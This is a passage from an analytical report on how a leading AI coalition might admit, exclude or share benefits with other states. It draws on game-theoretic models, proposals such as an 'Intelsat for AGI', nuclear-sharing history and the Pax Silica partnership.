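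For example, suppose an ally would gain 20 from joining and would raise an incumbent's own benefit by 1. If r towards the ally is 0.1, admitting it is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the incumbent, which refuses. Now suppose the ally would also stop selling chip-making machines to the rival, which would lower the rival's gain by 10. If r towards the rival is 0.5, admission is worth 1 − 2 + 5 = 4. A higher r towards the rival would make admission worth even more.

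This argument works only if membership changes what the ally does. If the ally would stop selling to the rival anyway, or would keep selling after joining, the 5 drops out of the calculation.

Recruiting a state from the rival bloc is worth more than recruiting a neutral one. In the seven-firm example, members of an association of four gain nothing by adding a fifth firm if the outsiders are all unaffiliated. But if they take it from a rival association of three, each member's score rises from 7 to 11.

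### Superpowers that bid for members

In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence*, Kikuchi and Liu (2023) model countries as points on a line, arranged by political outlook, such as their views on the rule of law and free speech. An established superpower is at one end and a rising one at the other. Each superpower can set up a club and choose its position on the line. Small countries benefit more from a club that is closer to them, and all members, including the superpower, share its cost.

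In one example, three small countries are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the line. A superpower's payoff is 1 minus the distance from its home to its club, minus its share of the cost. If the established superpower had no rival, it would put its club a quarter of the way along. All three countries would join, and it would get 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5.

But the rising superpower could then put its own club in the middle and attract all three. To prevent this, the established superpower puts its club in the middle from the start. The small countries join it and the rival gives up, but keeping these members halves the established superpower's payoff to 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

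In an AI coalition, the equivalent of moving the club might be accepting the members' standards on privacy or giving them more say over how the coalition uses its models.

The outcome changes abruptly as small countries come to depend more on both superpowers. At first no club forms. Then the established superpower forms a single large club. Beyond a certain point it can no longer keep its rival out, and the small countries divide equally between two clubs. Both superpowers then place their clubs at or near home, because concessions would no longer prevent a rival club.

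In Kikuchi and Liu's model, a superpower always benefits from an extra member, because each one lowers everyone's share of the cost, and it loses nothing when a small country gains. The model therefore shows how much a superpower might offer if it were not concerned about dilution. A superpower that minded its members' gains would offer less.

The model also assumes that a small country can belong to only one bloc. In June 2022 the World Bank had 189 members and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, had 105. There are fewer than 200 states, so roughly 100 or more must have belonged to both. If small states could also join two AI blocs, an established superpower could not use early membership to keep them away from its rival, and would have less reason to make concessions. But an established superpower worried about leaks would probably insist on exclusive loyalty.

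### Excluded states that build their own bloc

In November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed that states outside the two leading AI powers develop their own advanced AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls these states "AI bridge powers". They have substantial talent, data and computing capacity, but none has enough to stay at the frontier alone.

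Abecassis and colleagues think such states otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise its prices or cut them off. If they avoid it, they fall behind economically and militarily. Freely downloadable models reduce the dependency, but governments may stop companies from releasing the most powerful ones.

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. The most expensive training run is projected to cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the largest computing cluster about $21 billion. Ten countries could share the cluster for about $2 billion each.

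They also point out that 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of the 87 work in the United States, so a new project would have to persuade them to move.

Computing capacity is the weakest part of the plan. As of October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips (a widely used Nvidia model), China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 had 79,000, according to Epoch AI data cited by Abecassis and colleagues. The European Union plans five large data centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, which would narrow the gap. But American companies sell most of these chips, and the US government could restrict the supply if it saw the new bloc as a threat.

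The bloc would not have to match the leaders to affect their choices. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to give its members bargaining power over international rules, which the United States or China might otherwise set alone. It could also make a leading coalition more willing to admit the bloc's members.

The earlier applicant would gain 10 by joining and bring each incumbent 3, so the incumbents would admit it only if their r towards it was below 0.3. If it could get 6 from a rival bloc, refusing it would no longer keep it weak. Joining would bring it only 4 more, and the incumbents would admit it at any r below 0.75.

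The applicant therefore benefits from having a credible alternative, even one it never uses. However, an American-led coalition may not find the alternative credible if it depends on American chips.

Abecassis and colleagues propose different levels of participation, from founding members to research partners, so that the bloc could grow without giving everyone the same access. They also argue that a project whose members have different interests would be less able than a single state to withhold its technology from the rest of the world. If they are right, a second bloc might speed up the spread of AI even to states in neither bloc.

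### When the leader accepts its rival

Incumbents would normally admit a rival state last, but they may want an agreement with it if racing is dangerous enough. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips that could enforce international agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate when this would be so.

They give an equal agreement between two powers a value of 1 to each. Winning the race is worth more than 1, and losing it is worth 0. If the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of control over AI, both get 0. A state therefore prefers the agreement when

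value of winning × chance of no catastrophe × its chance of winning < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and at least 10% for the risk of catastrophe. With these figures, a state does better by keeping an agreement unless breaking it would give the state more than a 74% chance of winning. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without international coordination.

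The same formula applies to a leader deciding whether to sign an equal agreement, except that the leader starts with a better chance of winning. The table gives the risk of catastrophe above which the leader prefers to sign.

| Leader's chance of winning the race | If winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | any risk | 17% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% |

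A leader with an 80% chance of winning would therefore sign if it valued winning at 1.5 and thought the risk was 20%, but not if it thought the risk was 10%. According to Aarne and Petrie, a state that valued conquered territory and resources as highly as its own might value winning at 2 to 10. If the same leader valued winning at 3, it would race unless it thought the risk was above 58%.

The weaker side can make an agreement more likely by offering concessions. With a 10% risk and an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 1.5, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so terms worth 1.1 would be enough for it to agree. The weaker side can offer these terms and still do better than in a race, which would give it only 0.27 on average.

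Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because a state would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. If defeat is valued above catastrophe, racing becomes more attractive and the thresholds in the table rise.

The agreement in this calculation keeps the balance of power roughly as it is while both sides follow rules to avoid disaster. It does not require the leader to share its models, so a leading coalition could work with its main rival to limit the race and still exclude that rival from its own AGI project.

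## Sharing benefits while keeping power

A coalition can share some of the benefits of AGI with a state it hasn't fully admitted and keep the rest for its full members.

Suppose the applicant that would gain 10 by joining, and bring each incumbent 3, would get 4 of its 10 from medicines and a share of profits and 6 from new military power. Incumbents probably mind a neighbour's wealth less than its weapons, so let the relative-gains weight, r, be 0.1 for wealth and 0.8 for weapons. Full membership is worth 3 − 0.4 − 4.8 = −2.2 to each incumbent, so they refuse. If the applicant got only the medicines and profits, and contributed 2 instead of 3, its entry would be worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 to each incumbent. They would accept, and the applicant would get 4 instead of nothing.

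However, an applicant that could get 6 from a rival bloc would turn this offer down. Whether applicants accept depends largely on how much the coalition can offer without giving away power, and on whether applicants believe the offer will last.

### What each instrument gives away

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists options for sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds security guarantees and a say in decisions.

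| Instrument | What the recipient gets | What the incumbents give up | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or equity | Income to spend as it likes | Part of their profits | Future payments only |
| Supervised access to a model | Most of the model's civilian uses | Some of their economic lead | Yes, at once |
| Older or narrower models | Useful tools, but not the best | Little, while they stay ahead | Yes, if they run the models themselves |
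| Security guarantees | Protection, or a promise of restraint | Some freedom of action | Yes, by breaking their word |
| Votes | A say in how the coalition uses its AI | Some control | Only by breaking the treaty |
| The model itself | The ability to run and alter it without permission | Most of the advantage the model gave them | No |

Money gives recipients the most freedom, but Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in their summary of the GovAI report that it may leave them with no part in developing AI.

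With supervised access, the recipient sends requests to a model that runs on the provider's computers. Justen writes that the provider can limit this access by filtering the answers, monitoring use as it happens, slowing the model down, or capping the number of copies that run at once. The cap may matter most, because a state's power also depends on how many copies it can run.

Justen suggests offering models one to three generations old. Today such an offer would be worth little, because freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. It would be worth more if governments stopped companies from releasing powerful models, since the coalition's older models could then be better than anything on sale outside it.

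Security guarantees vary greatly in how much they require the AI leader to give up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a guarantee that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among major states. To give it, the leader would have to forgo most of its advantage. A less demanding guarantee is that the leader's AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leader could then pull ahead as far as it liked, provided it never used its lead in this way.

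Incumbents are safest sharing benefits they can withdraw, but the risk of withdrawal makes those benefits worth less to the recipient. GovAI warns that a country that had planned around shared benefits could end up more dependent than before if a leading state withdrew them. Sharing can also make a race worse. In some models of AI competition, technology given to a lagging state may bring it close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

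### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan for combining these instruments is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill published through Forethought in January 2026. He named it after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the Intelsat satellite network alone, but chose in 1964 to build it with allies. It started with 60.1% of the votes. The agreement limited later members to a combined 17% and guaranteed that the American share would never fall below 50.5%, so any number of countries could join without threatening American control. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over some of the European members.

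MacAskill's plan would likewise give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the United States run everything else, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

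| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Founders invest in proportion to their equity. A country is in good standing if it has agreed not to train frontier models without the project's permission and has not attacked members. These countries receive their 10% without paying, with half divided equally and half by population. They can also buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing get none of this, and members exclude them from all AI-related trade.

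Votes are allocated by equity, so the United States can decide most questions alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include what values to build into the AI, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights and whether to turn away a willing applicant.

Nothing major can pass without the United States, because all the other countries together hold 48%. The United States needs at least five of the eight other founders, so any four of those eight can block it. Since the nine founders together hold 67%, they can pass anything they all agree on, however many other countries have joined.

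The two-thirds vote may be a weaker check than it looks. Companies can buy equity, but it carries no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, which is just over two thirds. The rule about founders would then be the only limit on American power, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves that rule out.

The plan's main terms deal with different worries.

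| Term | Worry it addresses |
|---|---|
| Founders pay for their equity | Members that take a full share without contributing |
| Benefits go only to countries that stop frontier training | Outsiders that profit from others' caution while racing ahead |
| No AI trade with countries not in good standing | States that stay out because it is cheaper |
| 52% of votes for the United States, whoever joins | American loss of control |
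| Restricted access for non-members, without the weights | Members' loss of their lead |
| Founders' veto, shared kill switches and divided weights | American domination of the allies |
| Promise to respect sovereignty | The coalition's domination of outsiders |

The first three terms counter free-riding, much like the penalties in Nordhaus's climate club. The next two limit dilution. New investors get their votes from a reserved 23%, so the founders don't lose votes as more countries join. In effect, the plan has open membership for benefits but exclusive membership for control. A country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the governing board, so at most 22 more countries can get seats from the 23%, and the board can never have more than 31 members.

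The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar partnership with allies. It adds that Canada, France and Scandinavia could offer cheap energy, and that several states would each make a smaller bet instead of one state making a huge one.

MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about any international AGI project, in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe.

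### Spreading ownership through shares

Nick Bostrom's 2025 "open global investment" model needs no new treaty. Algon (2025) explains in *Open Global Investment* that one or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home government, and anybody in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares. Because property law already protects shareholders, Algon estimates that this would take months to set up, compared with years for an Intelsat for AGI.

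Shares can separate money from control almost completely. Suppose a company issues a million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10,000 founders' shares with 1,000 votes each. The ordinary shareholders would receive 99% of the profits and have 9% of the votes. (Bostrom's own illustration uses classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes.)

This makes the model a strong answer to dilution. The host country could let the whole world share in the profits while keeping nearly all its power, including the power to tax the company and to decide what it may sell abroad. But a rival government that owned a tenth of an American AGI company would still have no AGI of its own, and Washington could forbid the company to sell to it. The rival would have good reason to continue its own programme, and Bostrom expects it might, though he thinks a financial stake could make the programme a little less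 urgent.

Critics also doubt that the United States can credibly promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely but no less desirable, and that heavy demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country to honour its financial commitments. But the bond market is weak evidence here, because a government that borrows every year needs its lenders' trust, and it would no longer need that trust if AI made it enormously rich.

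### Whether the promises would hold

Everything in these plans except possession of the model depends on promises, which the leader could break with little risk once it was far enough ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, and might then give power back to other countries only if it chose to. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises a similar objection to a central project, that there may be nothing to stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power.

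*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to destroy them, and describes two difficulties. First, states usually keep promises because breaking them has consequences, such as sanctions or a loss of reputation, but these may be trivial to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had that advantage. Second, leaders and their aims change, so other states may believe today's president and still distrust the next one.

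*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment can change what two states stand to gain or lose when their survival is at stake.

Distrust brings dilution back. Suppose a state must give up an AI programme worth 3 to it in return for a partial membership worth 4, which the leader could later revoke, leaving the state with nothing. The state should accept only if it sees more than a 75% chance that the leader will keep its promise. If the leader could not take back half of the 4, a 50% chance would be enough, since 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A state with no trust in the leader would want at least 3 of the 4 to be irrevocable. Cash would work in principle, but a state that values its programme for the independence it brings would probably hold out for a share of control.

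Most countries have no frontier AI programme to give up, so they lose little by accepting a promise that may not hold. A coalition could probably bring well over a hundred of them into an outer circle on these terms. The promise matters most to the few states that could build a rival project, above all China. The coalition may also create more of these states because, as Justen notes, governments that expect to be paid for slowing down their AI programmes have a reason to speed them up first.

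Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where the other side is uncertain. An adversary might doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. If the adversary gave each of these a 50% chance, it would put the danger at 12.5%, and a modest reassurance might reduce that enough to prevent an attack. The promise also has to last only until the adversary catches up. Preventing an attack takes less reassurance than forming a coalition, because a state can decide not to bomb the leader's data centres and still refuse to close its own.

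### Split weights, kill switches and escrow

A leader's promises are more believable if the leader is less able to break them. MacAskill proposes encrypting the project's model weights and giving each founder a share of the key, so that the weights stay locked unless two thirds of the founders agree. He suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because a line through one point could cross the axis anywhere. With a suitable curve instead of a line, six of nine holders are needed to find the key.

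This protects a model in storage, but the founders have to unlock the model to use it, and half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States. The method therefore also depends on secure hardware that runs the model without letting the host government copy it. It can't stop a country with the chips and engineers from training a similar model by itself.

MacAskill's second safeguard is to put kill switches in the project's data centres and give the leaders of every founding country access to them. If the United States tried to take over the project after building AGI, an ally could shut the data centres down. A switch that any one founder can use alone would let even New Zealand halt the whole project. Requiring several founders to act together would prevent this but make the switch slower to use and easier to obstruct.

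MacAskill thinks that the United States might well refuse shared switches. A milder version he mentions would give each founder a fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy only its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the eight allies could destroy 15% of the chips, which would barely slow the United States. If they matched the planned location of the data centres, with half outside the United States, the allies' threat to destroy chips would be serious. Either way, the threat works only if the allies act before the United States has enough computing capacity elsewhere.

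The third remedy is escrow, in which states deposit something valuable with a neutral party and forfeit it if they break the agreement. Justen calls the idea speculative, and Patell and Guest put it among the mechanisms that depend partly on future technology. The deposit has to be worth more to the leader than what it would gain by cheating, and few things that a state owns today would be worth more than control of AGI. Escrow also cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, a problem that Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises about private deals.

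For deals between great powers, Forethought also considers AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their makers, agreements that expire, and a balance in which neither side ever gets far enough ahead to cheat successfully. To keep this balance, the two sides would grow at the same pace, monitor each other, and retaliate against small violations, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. Forethought warns that the balance could be too fragile. Even if it lasted, it would not let the leader share benefits while keeping power, because the leader would have to give up its lead to make its promise believable.

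### When generosity is cheap

If AGI is valuable enough, incumbents could give away large sums with little effect on their own wealth. Suppose an Intelsat for AGI earned $10 trillion a year and reserved 10% of it, or $1 trillion, for 150 countries in good standing. A country with 1% of their combined population would receive about $8 billion a year without investing anything, and the United States would still receive $5.2 trillion. Forethought argues that agreement is easier when a small fraction of the benefits is worth an enormous amount.

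The same reasoning can apply to two rivals. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If one wins a decisive advantage, it will control 10,000 and the loser will keep 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes that each extra unit matters less the more a state already has, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100, and the deal would give each state fifty times that amount.

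A leader with better odds will ask for more. By the same formula, these are the smallest guaranteed amounts that each side would accept.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

An even split remains acceptable to the leader until its chance of winning reaches about 92%. Some deal is possible even after that, but the rival gets less and less. The rival therefore does best to settle early, while nobody knows who will win.

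The argument's weak point is its assumption that each unit matters less than the one before. This is reasonable for income, since a country that is already a hundred times richer gains little from becoming two hundred times richer. But if both states value every unit equally, an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 is worth 5,000.5 units to each. They would need 10,001 units between them to accept a deal, and there are only 10,000 to divide.

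The value of power may not fall steadily as a state's share of it shrinks. In an organisation with majority voting, a country that goes from 60% of the votes to 52% gives up almost nothing, but one that goes from 52% to 49% loses control. A leading state could therefore be very generous with money and still fight over those last three points. If it wants to be able to overrule or defeat its rival, no amount of new wealth will make it accept equal power for the rival.

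The original Intelsat is a partial counterexample, because the United States eventually gave up control. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no country could have more than 40% of the votes, and the American company that ran the system began to hand over its management. But the United States had expected its technological lead to shrink, and it had already settled the early choices it cared about, such as which type of satellite to use. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance in AI is growing. MacAskill's draft treaty also postpones the permanent terms. Members would settle them within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, and by then the United States might no longer need its partners' chips, money or consent.

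## Who has been let in: nuclear and AI partnerships

The United States has dropped technology partners before, once it no longer needed their help. It built the atomic bomb during the Second World War with British and Canadian scientists, and in 1946 Congress ended the collaboration with both countries. That partnership is probably the closest precedent for a joint AGI project, because the partners were developing a technology that could shift the balance of power between them.

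### The atomic bomb, 1941 to 1958

Britain was ahead at first. In October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible, Roosevelt proposed working on it jointly. The British saw little to gain and were slow to reply. A year later the American programme was much larger, and the Americans began to withhold information because they thought Britain was getting more from the exchange than it gave.

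Churchill restored the partnership at Quebec in August 1943 in return for concessions. Under the Quebec Agreement, the two countries would not use the bomb against each other, and neither would use it against anyone else or tell a third country about it without the other's consent. Britain also gave up any claim to the commercial uses of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work.

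The junior partners both contributed to the project, Britain with some of its best physicists and Canada with uranium and a reactor laboratory in Montreal. The Soviet Union was fighting the same enemy, but neither Roosevelt nor Churchill told Stalin about the project. The agreement did not limit the size of the group, but its rule about third countries gave each partner a veto over new members.

In September 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full nuclear collaboration would continue after the war. Roosevelt died seven months later, and few American officials knew of the promise. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then barred the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country.

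Dilution only partly explains the law. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, and a Soviet spy ring in Canada had come to light a few months earlier. The law treated Britain exactly like the Soviet Union, which suggests fear of leaks more than rivalry with Britain. Britain also had less to offer by then, apart from its claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up its share of that uranium for two years, along with its veto over American use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of technical information.

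Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and had built a hydrogen bomb by the end of 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American leaders became keener to pool scientific work with allies. In 1958 Congress allowed the US government to share weapons information with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and it signed an agreement with the United States that July.

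The United States lost less relative position by renewing the partnership than it would have by continuing it in 1946. Suppose a bomb was worth 10 to Britain, British help was worth 1 to the United States, and the American relative-gains weight towards Britain, r, was 0.2. Sharing the bomb with a Britain that had none would have been worth 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 to the United States. Once Britain had its own bombs, sharing might have added only 2 to the value of what it had, so it would have been worth 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

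A state can therefore become easier to admit by showing that it could develop the technology without help. But France tested a bomb in 1960 and never got an agreement on the terms Britain did, so trust and a habit of working together mattered too.

### Which states help others build the bomb

According to *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010), France itself gave Israel sensitive nuclear help from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig asked why any state would give such help. He defined it as any state-sponsored transfer of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the facilities that produce it, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*.

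In a 2009 statistical study, Kroenig assembled a new data set of nuclear technology transfers and compared strategic and economic explanations for them. The supplier's strategic position mattered most, and he found no support for the idea that states sell nuclear technology because they need the money.

States were less likely to help a country that they could otherwise threaten with their own forces, more likely to help one that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to help any country if they depended on a superpower for protection. Kroenig argues that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts powerful states because they can no longer invade or coerce the countries that acquire them, while weak states lose little because they never had that option.

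France and Israel fit this well. They shared an enemy in Egypt, which supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria and led the Arab states opposed to Israel. France also had its own bomb from 1960, which made it less vulnerable to American objections. The Soviet Union's help to China from 1958 to 1960 fits less well, because the Soviet army could reach China easily. The Soviets stopped helping when relations soured, but China kept what it had learned. It tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969.

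If AGI is positional in the same way, the state with the greatest military reach will be the most reluctant to share it, and states behind the leader will be more willing to, especially with the leader's enemies. Sensitive nuclear transfers are rare, however, so a handful of deals strongly influence the statistical results. Most were also gifts or sales from one state to another, so they are better evidence of whether a state will share power at all than of how many partners it will accept.

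Kroenig warned on the political science site Good Authority that states have less reason to hold back nuclear exports once they lose a superpower's protection. If the United States shut an ally out of its AI coalition, that ally might likewise depend on it less and feel freer to share its own models or chip-making machines.

### A partner of the right strength

A state willing to share still has to choose a partner. Tucker, in *Partners and rivals* (1991), modelled joint projects in advanced technology between a stronger and a weaker player that might later compete. In the model, a very weak partner contributes little, while one that is nearly as strong contributes a lot but may overtake the stronger player. The stronger player therefore does best with a partner of intermediate strength.

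Tucker's formula for the stronger side's net payoff is

y = κx − αeˣ

where x is the weaker side's capability as a fraction of the stronger side's, κ is how much the stronger side gains from a more capable partner, α is its sensitivity to losing position, and e is about 2.718. If the two sides score 2 and 4 on a five-point scale of technical ability, x is 0.5. The payoff is highest when x is the natural logarithm of κ/α. The table takes κ as 10.

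| Sensitivity to lost position (α) | Best partner's strength, relative to the stronger side | Payment needed to make up the stronger side's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 69% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 51% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 36% | 6.4 |
| 8 | 22% | 7.8 |

The more a state minds losing position, the weaker the partner it prefers and the more that partner has to offer in return. Taken literally, the formula implies that even the best partner leaves the stronger side worse off overall unless α is below about 3.7. This fits Tucker's compensation principle, under which the weaker side has to offer better terms or a side-payment before a joint project can start. Britain made this kind of concession when it gave up commercial rights at Quebec.

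He tested the model on two aircraft projects involving France and Germany. In the 1970s, when their abilities differed moderately, they built the Alpha Jet training aircraft together. By the mid-1980s German industry had largely caught up, and France left the planned European fighter in 1985 to build its own. Two cases are limited evidence, and France had other reasons to leave, including that it wanted a plane that could fly from aircraft carriers.

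In the model, the best partners for an American-led AGI project are countries such as Britain, Japan or the Netherlands, which have real strengths but are unlikely to overtake the United States. China would be too strong, and most other countries would be too weak to justify including them. The model leaves out how much the partner gains from sharing, though, and Britain was easier to admit in 1958 because it had less to gain.

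### American chips in three tiers

The larger AI partnerships of 2025 and 2026 concern chips, supply chains and rules, and none is a joint AGI project. Seven European countries have founded a laboratory to build AI together, but it is too new to have a record of whom it turns away.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted other countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies could buy almost as many as they liked. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none. More than a hundred others could each buy roughly 50,000 over three years. That limit was less than a twentieth of what the United States had by October 2025. A country in the middle group could double its limit by matching American security and export rules.

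The rule kept its middle group from training the most advanced models but left it enough chips for ordinary use, in that sense sharing the benefits of AI without the power. Rivalry explains which countries got nothing, but it doesn't explain which got the most, since Poland (a NATO member) and Israel were both in the middle group. The drafters also cared about how well a country could stop chips from being smuggled to China, and about keeping the largest data centres in a few trusted places.

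The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule burdened American firms and harmed relations with the dozens of countries placed in its second tier. The same week, it announced plans for a very large data-centre campus in the United Arab Emirates, another second-tier country. Excluding countries meant lost sales and goodwill for the United States, and the new administration preferred to negotiate access one country at a time.

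### Pax Silica

The United States' main framework for AI partnerships is Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure the supply of everything AI depends on, from minerals to data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

The founders were friends of the United States, but each also had something to contribute. Durante, a Singapore academic, told Fortune (2025) that Japan and South Korea make advanced chips, Australia has critical minerals, Britain contributes intelligence and influence over technical standards, and Israel has strong AI and defence industries. Durante thought a small group could coordinate more easily on sensitive matters at the start, with an "outer ring" of countries such as the Netherlands and the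 United Arab Emirates.

The Pax Silica group grew from 24 members in June 2026, when the European Commission announced its signature in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), to 26 countries plus the European Union by late in the year. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, told IANS in *AI security* (2026) that it would go on expanding "in a way that we think makes sense for the group". The group is exclusive but has no published test for joining, much like the other international organisations in which Davis found flexible accession rules.

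Newer members also have something the founders need. Panama has the canal, Kazakhstan has minerals, the Gulf states have money and energy, and the Philippines has agreed to host an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that more than 70 Filipino organisations jointly oppose the hub, partly because it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day.

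Contributing does not guarantee membership, however. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but is only an observer, as is Canada, a close ally. France has chosen to keep its distance. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France had called the pact colonisation, and that the EU joined only two weeks after publishing plans to depend less on foreign technology.

Such doubts are common among allies. In *Allies and partners*, Scott and Pan (2026) write that allies fear an American "kill switch" that Washington could use to force a diplomatic concession. Scott and Pan recommend that the United States build its AI industry jointly with allies, who are strong in chipmaking, fast memory and mineral supply, where it is weak. In terms of Tucker's model, the allies contribute enough that they should not have to give up much to join.

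Ten members formed an inner group on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, a commitment to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure together. The signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably follow within days. The protected technologies include those whose theft would give hostile states a significant military or intelligence advantage, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

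Five of the ten signatories (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle group under the chip rule less than two years earlier. France, Canada and Taiwan had been in the top group but stayed outside the inner group. The American view of who belongs near the centre evidently changes with the administration, much faster than a treaty's membership could.

Pax Silica is weak evidence about AGI because its members share so little of positional value. They have promised to set up five working groups and to enforce their own rules better. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund, but Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Adding a member therefore takes almost nothing from the others. It may even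 strengthen their position relative to China by closing off one more of its sources of chips or minerals.

### Choosing a side

The United States has been stricter about members that also join China's side. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. The letter warned that a country could not stay in the American coalition and also join the Chinese one, according to China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026). The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026).

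Kazakhstan had already joined both, and it was still listed as a Pax Silica signatory late in the year. The United States may value its minerals more than its loyalty. If the United States did enforce the rule, Pax Silica would become more like the clubs in Kikuchi and Liu's model, where each small country can belong to only one bloc. The coalition might also lose members. A country that buys American chips and runs free Chinese models would have to give up one or the other, and some would give up the chips.

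### Restricted models and secret methods

Access to the strongest AI models is closer to what members of an AGI project would share. Britain appears to have the best access of any foreign government. In July 2026 its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic. Few customers get a model in that form. But a government can test a model without holding its weights, so this access adds much more to Britain's knowledge than to its power.

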